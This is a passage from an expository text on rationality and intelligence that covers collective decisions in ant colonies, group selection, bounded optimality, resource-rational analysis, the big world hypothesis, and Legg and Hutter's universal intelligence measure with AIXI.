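Rich and Liu think it is more useful to treat such cases as cooperation in the search for knowledge. On that view, someone who follows her own hint is like a player who puts tokens into the common pot. Her guess is irrational if her only goal is to be right herself, but it may be the best action if she also wants the people behind her to learn something. A researcher therefore needs evidence about what the members of a successful group were trying to achieve before calling them irrational.

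### Ants choosing a nest

Experiments on ants avoid much of this difficulty, because a worker and her colony both need a good nest. *Temnothorax* ants live in small colonies and move when something damages their nest. Scouts look for new sites and recruit other ants to the ones they accept. Researchers can make a single ant choose a nest and compare her choice with a colony's.

One test is whether adding a worse nest changes a choice between two others. People often fail similar tests. A shopper may switch from one camera to another after seeing a third that nobody would buy. This resembles a failure of Arrow's third condition, but in a single chooser. In *Rationality in collective decision-making by ant colonies*, Edwards and Pratt (2009) ran this test on colonies, using a decoy that was clearly worse than one of the two original nests. According to Scientific American's *Mindless Collectives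 Better at Rational Decision-Making Than Brainy Individuals*, the decoy did not mislead the colonies, although this kind of challenge often causes mistakes in other animals.

Sasaki and Pratt (2011), in *Emergence of group rationality from irrational individuals*, then compared colonies with isolated ants. The isolated ants changed their preference when they met a decoy, but intact colonies did not. According to Scientific American's article, this may be because an ant in a colony typically knows about only one of the nests, so she can't make the comparison that misleads an isolated ant.

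*A Simple Threshold Rule Is Sufficient to Explain Sophisticated Collective Decision-Making* shows how a colony could choose well without any ant comparing nests. Each ant accepts a nest if it meets her own standard, which is a form of satisficing. A lone ant whose standard is too high may reject every available nest, but in a colony the ants' standards can vary. If ten ants have standards of 1 through 10, a nest of quality 4 satisfies four of them and a nest of quality 3 satisfies three, so the better nest gets more support. Adding a nest of quality 2 doesn't change how many ants would accept either of the others. In a simulation in *Nature of collective decision-making by simple yes/no decision units*, an inferior third option similarly left the collective preference unchanged, though it affected the choices of some single units.

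Consistent choices can still be wrong, so accuracy needs a separate test. In *Ant colonies outperform individuals when a sensory discrimination task is difficult*, Sasaki, Granovskiy and colleagues (2013) had colonies and isolated ants choose between a better and a worse nest, and varied how much the nests differed. Colonies chose the better nest more often than isolated ants did when the difference was small, but less often when it was large.

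Sasaki and colleagues explain both results by positive feedback, in which ants at a nest recruit others, who then recruit more. Suppose the number of ants at a good nest grows by 10 per cent a minute and the number at a slightly worse one by 8 per cent. If they start with equal numbers, the good nest will have 2.5 times as many ants after 50 minutes, so feedback has turned a small difference into a large one. But if scouts find the worse nest 50 minutes earlier, it will lead by 47 to 1 when recruitment to the good nest starts. The good nest would need another three and a half hours to catch up, and the colony may have moved into the worse one by then. An isolated ant that has seen both nests doesn't have this problem, and she rarely makes a mistake when the difference is obvious.

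Other comparisons favour colonies in some respects. Sasaki, Pratt and Kacelnik (2018), in *Parallel vs. comparative evaluation of alternative options by colonies and individuals*, describe lone ants as more prone than colonies to choice overload, deciding less well as the number of options grows. *Nest attributes influence choice accuracy, but not decision latency in acorn ants* summarises earlier findings that lone ants take longer to move when two nests are similar, while colonies take less time.

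This doesn't show that groups are generally more rational than their members. *Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback* argues that any group that relies on positive feedback will look irrational under some conditions. Its example is the slime mould, a single large cell that has no brain and makes decisions through interactions between its parts. A slime mould changes its preference between two foods when a third is available. The comparison may also be unfair to the lone ants. *Collective versus individual cognition in decision-making by ant colonies* (Pratt, Sasaki and Shaffer, 2010) reports that an ant can make the colony's decision alone if she has access to all the options, but workers did not evolve to choose nests by themselves.

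### Does natural selection give a group its own interest?

Biologists disagree about whether natural selection gives groups interests of their own. A dark, safe nest seems good for an ant colony, for example, but if the colony has an interest of its own, something must have produced it.

The dispute concerns behaviour that helps a group but puts the helper at a disadvantage within it. Suppose there are two groups of 100 animals. Helpers benefit everyone in their group, but each helper has one fewer offspring than the non-helpers in its group.

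| | Helpers | Others | Offspring per helper | Offspring per other member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 80 | 20 | 9 | 10 |
| Group 2 | 20 | 80 | 3 | 4 |

In both groups, helpers have fewer offspring each than the others, so their share falls from 80 to 78 per cent in group 1 and from 20 to 16 per cent in group 2. But helpers have 780 offspring in total and the others have 520, so the helpers' share of the whole population rises from 50 to 60 per cent. It rises because most helpers live in the group that grows faster. If both groups had started with half helpers, their overall share would have fallen.

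A biologist can describe this as selection between groups outweighing selection within them. Another description of the same births is that helpers have more offspring on average, 7.8 compared with 5.2, because they tend to live with other helpers, as relatives often do.

Tooby (2012) prefers the second kind of description in *Genic Selection and Adaptationism*, an essay in a debate that the psychologist Steven Pinker started. Tooby complains that "group selection" has had so many meanings that people arguing about it misunderstand each other. Before the 1960s, biologists used it to explain almost anything that seemed good for a species. V. C. Wynne-Edwards, for example, argued that animals limit their breeding so that their group doesn't outgrow its food supply. Tooby insists that an explanation must show how the effects of particular genes lead to more copies of those genes.

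He accepts that animals can behave in ways that work only in groups, such as hunting together, but denies that this requires any sacrifice. In his example, a one-dollar lottery ticket returns one dollar on average, and a four-dollar ticket returns sixteen. Four people with a dollar each do best by pooling their money, since each can then expect four dollars, and all of them act in their own interest. He also says that nobody has established a clear case of a human genetic trait that spread because it helped groups even though selection within groups opposed it.

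Robert Boyd and Sarah Mathew reply in the same debate that biologists can't avoid explaining what things are for at the level of groups. Hundreds of genes affect the shape of the human pelvis, and biologists explain that shape by how it helps a person walk. At the level of genes, they argue, a person is already a group. Genes within one body sometimes compete, just as bees within a hive do when workers lay eggs and other workers destroy those eggs. Biologists can say what a pelvis is for despite such conflict, so they should also be able to say what a termite mound's cooling system is for.

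Tooby agrees that there is conflict within bodies. In 1981, he and Leda Cosmides argued that an individual is better understood as a colony of genes with different interests. But he concludes that there is no simple hierarchy of levels, each with its own interest, because the same animal can belong to hundreds of overlapping partnerships and groups that favour incompatible behaviour.

The two sides disagree less about what evolves than about how to describe it. Tooby himself says that the approaches differ in name only, as long as biologists correctly describe the behaviour of both the individuals and the group. It is reasonable to ask which mound is best for a termite colony, because selection has largely aligned its members' interests. That reasoning doesn't apply to the three couriers. Even if natural selection did favour some human groups over others, we would learn from this which groups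 left more descendants, and the couriers have no reason to choose their opening time on that basis.

### One definition for ants and colonies

A definition based on achieving goals can cover individuals and groups. *A Theory of Intelligences* (Hochberg, 2024) proposes one for every kind of system, including physical systems, animals, people and machines. It separates solving, which means reducing the uncertainty immediately ahead, from planning, which means dividing a goal into steps. It can also measure intelligence relative to the goal's difficulty, which is the goal's complexity compared with the ability of the system itself or of a benchmark.

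The choice of benchmark would matter a great deal for ants. An isolated ant finds it harder than a colony does to tell apart two nests that differ only slightly. If we measure difficulty by each system's own ability, an ant that succeeds deserves more credit than a colony that does the same. To find out which chooses better, we have to give both the same nests and score them the same way.

Applying the same definition to a group and its members also doesn't let us infer the intelligence of one from the other. The scientists who got stuck on their favourite theories when alone formed a successful community. The ants could spot an obvious difference, but their colonies sometimes missed it. We have to test the group itself, with its actual means of communication, because a plan that its members can't coordinate is not an action the group can take.

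Anyone who calls a group intelligent must therefore specify its members, what they can tell each other, the tasks, the period and the utility function. An individual's own preferences may supply that function, but for a group whose members disagree, it must include a rule for combining their interests and, if the rule compares or adds utilities, a common scale. An ant colony can pass a test of nest choice without these questions being settled, because all its members need the same nest. For the couriers, each of the three opening times is the best action under some reasonable rule, so nobody can grade their decision without first choosing a rule.

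## Bounded optimality: the best program for a given machine

A utility function defines success for an agent or a group, but a machine with limited speed or memory may still be unable to find the best action. Russell and Subramanian therefore apply "best" to programs instead of actions. They call an agent bounded-optimal if no other program its architecture could run would do better in the given task environment. The AI researcher Eric Horvitz had used the phrase "bounded optimality" in 1987, though less precisely.

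### From the machine to its best program

The definition starts with an architecture, *M*, which Russell and Subramanian treat as a fixed interpreter. At each time step, *M* takes the program, the program's internal state and the latest percept, runs a limited number of instructions, and outputs a new internal state and an action. If the program hasn't reached a decision by then, the action may be to do nothing.

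Only some programs can run on the machine. Write *L<sub>M</sub>* for the set of them, and Agent(*l*, *M*) for the policy that program *l* produces when *M* runs it. The feasible policies are those that some program produces:

$$\text{Feasible}(M) = \{\, f : f = \text{Agent}(l, M) \text{ for some } l \in L_M \,\}$$

A policy in this sense includes the machine's delays. If the delivery robot needs 8 minutes to work through its timetable, its action at 9:08 is based on what it perceived at 9:00. The same program on a faster processor produces a different policy.

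The value of a program is the utility of the events that follow when the machine runs it, averaged over the environments the agent might face. If *p*(*E*) is the probability of environment *E*, then

$$V(l, M) = \sum_{E} p(E)\; U\big(\text{events that Agent}(l, M) \text{ produces in } E\big)$$

and the bounded-optimal program is the one with the highest value:

$$l_{\text{opt}} = \arg\max_{l \in L_M} V(l, M)$$

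Perfect rationality takes the same maximum over all policies, including those that no program could produce, so the bounded-optimal program can never score higher than the perfectly rational policy. The gap between their scores is the performance lost to the machine's limits. Suppose the robot with the timetable can run only two programs, one that always calculates and one that always takes the road. A perfectly rational robot would know the state of the bridge at once and average 14 minutes per delivery. The bounded-optimal program always takes the road and averages 20 minutes.

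By this measure, the chess program that searches every game to the end may have a very low value, because it ignores the clock, as Russell and Subramanian point out, and loses on time. The best program for a personal computer playing grandmasters under tournament rules has to settle for good moves it can find quickly.

This definition avoids the regress of deciding how to decide, because the program that the designer scores already includes any deliberation about deliberation.

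### Why a best program exists

Suppose the chess computer has 8 megabytes of program memory, or 67,108,864 bits. The memory can then hold 2<sup>67,108,864</sup> different programs, a number with about 20 million digits. Only a tiny share of these programs play legal chess, but because the number of programs is finite, at least one must have the highest value.

This is why Russell says that his definition must have a solution. An infinite set of options may have no best member. The player who earned 1 − 1/*n* dollars by naming *n* had no best choice, but a machine with a three-digit display would have one, 999, because it can't show a higher number. Several programs may tie for best, for instance if they differ only in memory they never use.

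Some program can meet the standard that bounded optimality sets, but the argument doesn't identify which one. Russell and Subramanian write that they are "not yet ready to announce" the best chess program for an 8-megabyte computer. Even when a program is the best, there is usually no feasible way to confirm it. The strict definition had the same problem with the corridor robot that satisfied 990 cards.

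For very simple machines, a designer can find a program and prove that it is the best. The simulated mail sorter had 40 neural networks to choose from. There are about a trillion ways to pick some of them and run them in order of increasing accuracy, but Russell and Subramanian's dynamic programming method needs only on the order of a million steps to find the best sequence.

### Allowing for a faster machine

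Under the strict version of bounded optimality, a small change to the computer, such as a slight increase in speed or one faster instruction, may change which program is best. Russell and Subramanian therefore propose a looser standard, asymptotic bounded optimality. They model it on computer scientists' practice of comparing algorithms by how fast their running time grows, ignoring constant factors.

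Let *V*\*(*l*, *M*, *n*) be the lowest value that program *l* achieves on machine *M* in any environment of complexity *n*. The program is asymptotically bounded-optimal if there are two fixed numbers, *k* and *n*<sub>0</sub>, such that

$$V^*(l, kM, n) \ge V^*(l', M, n) \quad \text{for every program } l' \text{ and every } n > n_0$$

where *kM* is the same machine made *k* times faster, or with *k* times as much memory. In other words, the program may need better hardware, but with that hardware its worst result must match or beat the worst result of any rival on the original machine, once the environments are complex enough. Russell and Subramanian say that such a program is "basically along the right lines". When the task is just to read an input and output a correct answer as soon as possible, the standard is equivalent to the usual one for an efficient algorithm.

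Under the looser standard, we can build one program for many deadlines. In the earlier example with quick, medium and slow procedures, the strictly best program depends on the deadline. A universal program runs the best program for a 1-second deadline, then those for 2, 4 and 8 seconds, and keeps doubling the deadline until it has to act. In this example, it does nothing for the first deadline, runs the quick procedure for each of the next two, and then runs the slow one.

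On a machine four times as fast, the universal program has an answer of quality 0.2 after half a second and one of quality 0.7 after 2.75 seconds. If the deadline is equally likely to come at any moment in the first 10 seconds, one of the best programs for the original machine runs the quick procedure and then the medium one. It has an answer of quality 0.2 after 2 seconds and one of quality 0.5 after 7, so the universal program on the faster machine never has a worse answer.

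A factor of four is always enough if each part of the universal program is the best for its deadline. Suppose a rival acts after *t* seconds. The first deadline in the doubling series that is at least *t* is less than 2*t*, and the deadlines up to and including it add up to less than 4*t*.

The looseness has drawbacks for defining intelligence. A program might qualify even if it would play well only on a machine a million times faster. Russell and Subramanian say they would be happy with a qualifying program "unless *k* were enormous", but they don't say how large is too large. The standard also rules out no program for any single task of limited complexity. Every chess program passes, even one that resigns on the first move, because we can set *n*<sub>0</sub> above the complexity of ordinary chess, which leaves nothing to compare.

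### A best program on a bad machine

Bounded optimality doesn't answer the objection that "best" is incomplete. Someone still has to specify the environments, their probabilities and the utility function, and now also the machine. Two designers who disagree about how often the drawbridge is up may disagree about the best program for the same robot. In a group, the environment also includes the other agents' programs. Russell and Subramanian describe Neyman's theorem about finite automata as essentially a bounded-optimality result, with a limit on memory instead of speed. But tit-for-tat was a best program for one gate robot only because the other robot was running it too.

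Defenders can again reply that the standard is exact once the designer has specified the machine and the task environment. Russell and Subramanian also speculate that the choice of machine often won't matter much under the looser standard. They expect good designs to remain good over a fairly wide range of machines and environments, as long as the computer is neither so small that minor changes alter the best design nor so powerful that it can calculate the optimum directly.

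Very simple machines cause a different problem.

1. An agent is bounded-optimal if it runs the best program that its machine can run.
2. Some machines are so simple that even their best program does almost nothing.
3. Nobody would call an agent with such a machine intelligent, however well someone chose its program.
4. Therefore an agent can be bounded-optimal without being intelligent.

A thermostat that senses only "cold" or "warm" and can only switch a heater on or off has four possible policies. The best is to heat only when it's cold, which is what an ordinary thermostat does, so it is bounded-optimal. A strong chess program is not bounded-optimal if its computer could run a stronger one. In an invented example, three machines each play 100 games against the same opponents.

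| Machine | Points scored | Points the best program would score | Bounded-optimal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy with room for one simple rule | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Old computer | 40 | 70 | No |
| New computer | 60 | 95 | No |

Only the worst player is bounded-optimal. The old computer's program would be too if someone copied it onto a chip of the same speed that can't run anything else. It would play the same moves, but it would be the best program its machine can run because it would be the only one. Copying any program onto such a chip would make it bounded-optimal, however bad it is.

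Russell and Subramanian make a narrower claim, that AI is the study of bounded optimality, particularly for "complex task environments and reasonably powerful computing devices". This excludes the thermostat and probably the chip, but "reasonably powerful" is vague. They also mention Christopher Cherniak's 1986 proposal to define minimal rationality, a lower limit on a rational agent's powers of reasoning. A definition of intelligence could combine such a minimum with bounded optimality, but the new computer would still not count as intelligent because it plays below its potential.

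It is simpler to treat the two columns of scores as measures of different things. The points a machine scores measure its ability at chess, and how close it comes to its best possible score measures how well its designer used the hardware. The new computer is better at chess, but the toy's designer made better use of the hardware. Bounded optimality is useful to a designer who has to work with a given machine, but it can't rank agents by ability.

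### Human mistakes as a good use of limited resources

As Lieder (2020) recounts in *Précis of Beyond Bounded Rationality*, the discovery of cognitive biases in the 1970s made people question whether humans are rational. In an experiment that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1974, participants watched a wheel of fortune stop at either 10 or 65. They said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 in the group that saw 10 and 45 in the group that saw 65, although the wheel had nothing to do with the question. Psychologists call this effect anchoring.

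In *Resource-rational analysis* (2020), Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths try to reconcile such apparent irrationality with the mind's impressive abilities by treating human thought as the best use of limited computing resources. Their method extends John Anderson's rational analysis. Anderson had told analysts to make "minimal assumptions about computational limitations", but his successors often made none, as Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2020) observe in *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation*. A resource-rational analyst accounts from the start for the resources each computation uses, and looks for the way of thinking that best balances the quality of the resulting actions against the resources used.

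Bounded optimality might explain anchoring. Suppose a participant starts from the number on the wheel and would reach 35 per cent if she thought for long enough. Each second of thought closes a tenth of the remaining gap, and she would accept one more percentage point of error to save a second. She should stop when the gap is down to about 10 points, because another second would then reduce her error by only about one point. If she saw 10 she stops near 25, and if she saw 65 she stops near 45. Her bias would then result from a sensible trade of accuracy for speed.

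The example reproduces both medians, but this is no evidence that people think this way, because anyone can pick its three adjustable numbers (the 35 per cent, the tenth and the penalty per second) to match two results. Real models face the same objection as the foraging currencies if researchers choose the penalties after seeing the behaviour. Russell says that "if you make enough assumptions", you can show that people's so-called mistakes come from a program well suited to human hardware.

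As with the honeybees, we can test the model by predicting what will happen when the trade-off changes. If the experimenter doubles the penalty for errors, the participant in the example should think until the gap is about 5 points, so the medians should move to about 30 and 40. If they didn't move, this version of the model would be wrong.

Bogacz and colleagues ran a test of this kind in their speed–accuracy experiments. On average, people took longer than they should have, unless they valued accuracy for its own sake. The experiments therefore don't fully support the claim, in an essay published by Edge, that human cognition is "finely tuned" to make the most of its limited resources.

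### Who finds the best program?

Critics of resource-rational analysis also doubt that anyone could solve the problem it poses. Rich and colleagues quote an objection from Gerd Gigerenzer, Ralph Hertwig and Thorsten Pachur that optimisation "becomes more demanding mathematically with each constraint added". Lieder and Griffiths answer that people rarely have to solve the problem themselves, because evolution has already produced good mechanisms for most decisions. A commentary, *The evolutionary foundations of resource-rational analysis* (2020), supports this appeal to evolution, arguing that a need for efficiency drove the evolution of human and animal minds.

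Rich and colleagues tested this answer by stating evolution's task as a formal problem. The input is a set of situations, a fixed way of perceiving them, a set of actions, and a score for each action in each situation. The task is to find a mind of a permitted type whose average score reaches some threshold and whose resource use stays within a limit. They prove that this task is intractable whether the permitted minds are resource-rational, consist of simple heuristics, or consist of specialised modules.

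Their proofs start from a puzzle known to be NP-hard. Given a list of possible three-person teams, the solver has to say whether some selection of teams includes every person exactly once. Rich and colleagues show how to translate any such puzzle quickly into a problem of finding a well-adapted mind, so a fast general method for finding such minds would also solve the puzzle quickly.

Finding a classically rational mind is tractable. One short program, which evaluates every action and takes the one with the highest expected utility, is right for every set of situations, so evolution would only have to supply that program. The resulting animal might need longer than its lifetime to choose an action, so the tractability of finding such a mind doesn't make classical rationality a better account of real minds. Rich and colleagues acknowledge that other obstacles could have prevented a classically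 rational mind from evolving. They conclude that resource-rational theorists have moved the hard work from the mind to evolution without making it any easier.

It doesn't help a defender much to reply that evolution only searches for something good enough, because the threshold in the formal problem can be lower than the maximum, so the proof already covers many such cases. Rich and colleagues also argue that random variation and selection can't escape the limits on efficient computation. A better reply, also used in the debate over human-like AI, is that evolution had to solve only one case of the general problem, which may have been an easy one. Rich and colleagues suspect that the world is "friendly" to minds and to evolution, meaning that it mostly presents tasks they can solve, but say this is not yet an explanation. They would bet that evolution did only part of the work and left minds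 able to configure their own strategies.

In artificial systems, a search for the best program is sometimes guaranteed to come close with high probability. Russell and Subramanian consider a learning method that finds a decision procedure for each running time. If each procedure is within 0.02 of the best possible quality, and the method estimates its quality to within 0.01, then a program built from these procedures has a value within 0.02 + 2 × 0.01 = 0.04 of the best program's. If each of these two assumptions has a 1 per cent chance of failing for any one procedure, and the best program uses three procedures, this bound holds with a probability of more than 94 per cent. For some kinds of procedure, the number of training examples required grows only polynomially.

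The difficulty of finding the best program doesn't refute the definition, because a best program exists whether or not anybody finds it. That difficulty does count against claims that people or machines are bounded-optimal. An approximate search by a designer or by evolution may produce a very good program, but one that is 0.04 short of the best is not strictly bounded-optimal.

### Where the program ends and the body begins

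In Russell and Subramanian's scheme, the architecture stays fixed and the designer chooses the program. The two are hard to separate in agents with bodies. A robot hand with soft rubber fingers can pick up an egg because the fingers mould to the shell, while a hand with steel fingers needs sensors and software to avoid crushing it. The soft rubber replaces part of the program. In animals, learning changes the connections between neurons, which are both part of the machine and a record of what the animal has learned.

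Even on an ordinary computer, we can draw the line between program and machine in more than one place. Suppose the 8-megabyte machine contains a chess program with ten on-off settings. If the whole contents of the memory count as the program, there are 2<sup>67,108,864</sup> possible programs. If the chess software counts as part of the machine, there are only 1,024, one for each combination of settings. The best combination is bounded-optimal on the second view, but almost certainly not on the first.

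For a designer, the program is whatever she can still change. An engineer who buys a finished robot hand should treat its fingers as given, while the manufacturer should compare rubber fingers with steel ones. An animal has no designer, so what we count as its program depends on the timescale. Over one lifetime, we can treat the inherited brain as the architecture and what the animal learns as the program, but over a million years evolution can change both.

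Like the strict definition, the formula for a program's value leaves out the energy used in computing, so two programs with the same policy have the same value even if one drains the battery sooner. To count that energy, a designer has to treat the battery as part of the environment and let computation drain it, which makes the machine part of the world it acts on.

### Agents smaller than their world

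In 2024, Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton proposed the big world hypothesis, which is that the world is always much bigger than any agent in it. An agent in such a world can't store the ideal policy, so it has to keep adjusting an approximate one as its circumstances change. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that Javed and Sutton expect the hypothesis to remain true even as computing power grows exponentially, partly because that growth also lets agents sense the world in finer detail.

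The hypothesis affects which program is best. Suppose a city has 1,000 streets, half of them permanently closed to robots, in 100 neighbourhoods of ten streets each. A robot spends 30 days in each neighbourhood and can remember only ten streets. If it learns the first neighbourhood perfectly and then stops learning, it has to guess which streets are closed everywhere else, so it is right 50.5 per cent of the time. If it spends a day guessing in each new neighbourhood and then replaces its old memories with new ones, it is right 98 per cent of the time. Because the city never changes, a robot that could remember all 1,000 streets could eventually stop learning, but the smaller robot should always keep learning.

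Russell and Subramanian foresaw this in 1995, when they wrote that an agent whose program is too small may have no stable best configuration, and would have to adapt to the short term and rewrite itself as it became obsolete. Their definition can handle such agents because a program's internal state can change while the program stays the same. For example, "Replace the old streets with the new ones" is one fixed program, even though the streets it stores keep changing. For an agent in a big world, the bounded-optimal program is therefore likely to be a learning program that also decides what to forget.

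*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* contrasts the hypothesis that agents will remain too small for their world with the platonic representation hypothesis of Huh and colleagues (2024), which holds that AI models are converging on a shared representation of reality. If the latter is right, an agent might train in a learned simulation of the world and then act well in the real one without further training.

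Researchers usually model a big world by limiting the agent, for example by capping its memory, computation or energy. Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) argue in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* that such limits can be ad hoc and can prevent researchers from benefiting from larger agents. They instead derive the limit from the agent being part of its environment.

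Lewandowski and colleagues give Conway's Game of Life as an example of a suitable environment. It is an infinite grid of black and white cells, where each cell's next colour depends only on its present colour and those of its eight neighbours. Patterns in the grid can still carry out any computation, so a finite group of cells can act as an agent, with some cells holding its input, some its output, and the rest its internal state. They prove that if the input cells are exactly the surrounding cells that affect the internal state, the group behaves like an ordinary agent with a policy, in an environment it can only partly observe. This precisely separates the agent from the rest of the world, but it doesn't separate the agent's program from its body. An agent of any size is still finite in an infinite grid, so nobody has to impose a limit on it.

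Lewandowski and colleagues also replace the designer's utility function with a measure they call interactivity. An agent scores highly if its future behaviour is complex but predictable from its past experience. Repeating one action forever scores badly because it is too simple, and acting at random scores badly because past experience doesn't help predict it. They prove that an agent's size limits its interactivity, and argue that an agent that stops learning scores lower than it could. In their experiments, standard deep neural networks struggled to sustain interactivity. Deep linear networks, which leave out the nonlinear step between layers, sustained more of it as they grew.

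The conclusion that every agent should keep learning depends on this measure, because an agent that seeks interactivity has to keep finding new things to learn. A thermostat in the same infinite grid could keep a room at 20 degrees without learning anything. With an ordinary utility function, an agent's need to keep learning depends on its task as well as its size. A robot that can remember ten streets and will never leave its first neighbourhood should stop learning once it knows those streets.

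## Universal intelligence: averaging performance over all environments

Bounded optimality picks out a best program only after someone has chosen the environments and the utility function. Legg and Hutter tried to avoid that choice by scoring an agent in every environment a computer could simulate and adding up the results.

### The formula term by term

In their scheme, an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent replies with an action. The agent's goal is always to collect reward, but one environment may pay for winning at chess and another for escaping from a maze. The universal intelligence of an agent π is

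$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

Here *E* is the set of environments, *V* is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ, and *K*(μ) is that environment's complexity.

Legg and Hutter include only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. Without this limit, they would have to decide how much later rewards count. Researchers often do that by shrinking a reward by a fixed factor for each cycle of delay. But somebody has to pick the factor, and with a factor of 0.95 an agent hardly plans more than 20 cycles ahead. With a limit on the total, each environment determines how much its early and late rewards count. In one example, an agent stands at the bottom of a playground slide. If it rests in cycle *k*, it earns 2<sup>−*k*−4</sup>. If it climbs in cycle *k*, it earns nothing in that cycle, then slides down in the next and earns 2<sup>−(*k*+1)</sup>.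 Counting from cycle 1, an agent that always rests earns 1/16 in total, and one that climbs whenever it can earns 1/3.

The set *E* contains every such environment whose probabilities a program can calculate. These environments can involve chance, since a program can output a probability of one half for a coin landing heads. Legg and Hutter leave out uncomputable environments because no computer could run a test in them. They add that nothing in standard physics suggests that our universe is uncomputable.

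Infinitely many environments can't all have the same weight, so Legg and Hutter give more weight to simpler ones. The complexity of an environment is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a fixed general-purpose computer, the reference machine. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program with a loop can print it. Most strings of a trillion coin flips can't be printed by a program much shorter than the string itself. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so an environment with a complexity of 10 bits counts 1,024 times as much as one with a complexity of 20 bits.

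This weighting is based on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. Most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2*k*<sup>4</sup> − 20*k*<sup>3</sup> + 70*k*<sup>2</sup> − 98*k* + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8, but its next value is 58. Legg and Hutter want the measure to reward agents that expect 10. A complex environment can still be easy, for example if it gives the full reward whatever the agent does.

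The weights produce some plausible rankings. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue does very well at chess, but chess is only one fairly complex environment, and Deep Blue can't exploit even trivial patterns elsewhere. Legg and Hutter therefore rank it below a crude learner that records which action has brought the most reward after each observation.

### AIXI, the agent with the highest score

The agent that maximises this score is AIXI, which Hutter had designed earlier. AIXI starts by giving each environment a probability proportional to its weight, and revises these probabilities after every percept. It then considers all possible futures and takes the action with the highest expected reward.

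Suppose only two environments are still possible, with complexities of 3 and 5. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/32, so AIXI gives them probabilities of 80 and 20 per cent. Going left earns a reward of 0.5 in the first environment and nothing in the second, while going right earns nothing in the first and 1 in the second. The expected reward is 0.4 for left and 0.2 for right, so AIXI goes left. Now suppose that, before choosing, AIXI receives a percept that was certain to occur in the second environment but had only a 10 per cent chance in the first. The probabilities become about 29 and 71 per cent. The expected reward is now about 0.14 for left and 0.71 for right, so AIXI goes right.

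This is the formula for perfect rationality with the agent's prior knowledge filled in. AIXI's prior comes from program lengths rather than a designer's opinion about the task.

No computer can run AIXI, because no program can calculate complexity. If one could, someone could write a short program that goes through all strings in order until it finds one with a complexity above a million bits, and prints it. But this program is far shorter than a million bits, so the string it prints has a complexity below a million bits, which is a contradiction. Legg and Hutter add that even if complexity were computable, working out AIXI's expectations would be infeasible.

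The score itself is uncomputable for the same reason. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) describes it as "only asymptotically computable", which makes it hard to turn into a practical test. Legg and Hutter suggest testing agents on a sample of environments and replacing complexity with a measure that also counts a program's running time. José Hernández-Orallo's C-Test already uses such a measure for letter puzzles. It assigns a complexity of 9 to "a, d, g, j", which continues with m, and 12 to "a, a, z, c, y, e, x", which continues with g.

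### Changing the reference machine

A program that is short on one computer may be long on another. Suppose agent X earns the full reward of 1 in environment 1, agent Y earns the full reward of 1 in environment 2, and each earns nothing anywhere else. Environments 1 and 2 have complexities of 2 and 4 on one reference machine, and 4 and 2 on another.

| Reference machine | Weight of environment 1 | Weight of environment 2 | X's score | Y's score |
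|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.25 | 0.0625 |
| Second | 0.0625 | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.25 |

X is four times as intelligent as Y on the first machine but a quarter as intelligent as Y on the second, although neither agent has changed.

A theorem limits how much an environment's complexity can depend on the choice of machine. Any general-purpose computer can run another's programs with the help of a translator, so the complexities on two machines differ by at most the length of a translator. But a difference of 2 bits changes an environment's weight by a factor of 4, and a difference of 100 bits changes it by a factor of 2<sup>100</sup>.

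A bad choice of machine does little harm in pure prediction. Someone predicting the next digit of a series sees the true digit whatever they guessed, so the bad choice causes only a limited number of extra errors. An agent's actions, however, affect what it sees. If its prior leads it to avoid part of the world, it may never find the evidence that would correct the prior.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved how severe this problem can be. They take any computable policy, however foolish, and construct an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but gives no reward forever after the first departure. With a suitable reference machine, this environment has most of the weight. An agent that keeps to the policy sees exactly what it would see without the threat of losing all reward, so it never gets evidence against that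 threat.

Suppose AIXI gives the threat a probability of 5/6 and expects a third of the maximum reward if it keeps to the policy. Departing from the policy yields no reward if the threat is real and at most the maximum if it isn't. The expected reward from departing is therefore at most a sixth of the maximum, so AIXI keeps to the policy. If the task is to predict a series of bits and the policy gets only one in three right, AIXI does worse than guessing by coin toss, which gets half right on average.

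It follows that some versions of AIXI score arbitrarily close to the lowest possible universal intelligence when the measure uses a different machine from theirs. One can also keep AIXI fixed and choose the measure to make it score badly. Suppose 99 per cent of the weight goes to an environment that never gives any reward if the agent's first action is the one AIXI would take, and gives the full reward otherwise. AIXI then scores at most 0.01, and any agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.99. With a suitable machine, even an agent that does nothing can score arbitrarily close to the maximum.

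If only the agent's first *m* cycles count, there is a machine on which all policies are equally good. Every program for this machine begins with *m* bits, one for each of the agent's first *m* actions. When a bit is 1, the machine replaces the agent's action with the other of its two possible actions. Since all patterns of bits carry equal weight, the environment receives a random series of actions whatever the agent does.

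### Every policy is Pareto optimal

Hutter had also proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter proved that every policy meets this standard, including one that does nothing, so although the standard seems not to depend on weights, it can't show that AIXI is better than any other policy.

No policy B beats another policy A in this sense. To do so, B would have to act differently from A after some history that both can reach. But some computable environment reproduces this history, then gives the full reward forever to an agent that does what A does, and nothing to any other. B does worse than A in that environment.

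The same construction also gives an environment where B does better than A. So whenever two deterministic agents behave differently, each does better than the other in some environment. Because a suitable machine can give any one environment nearly all the weight, the ranking of any two such agents depends on the machine, as it did for X and Y.

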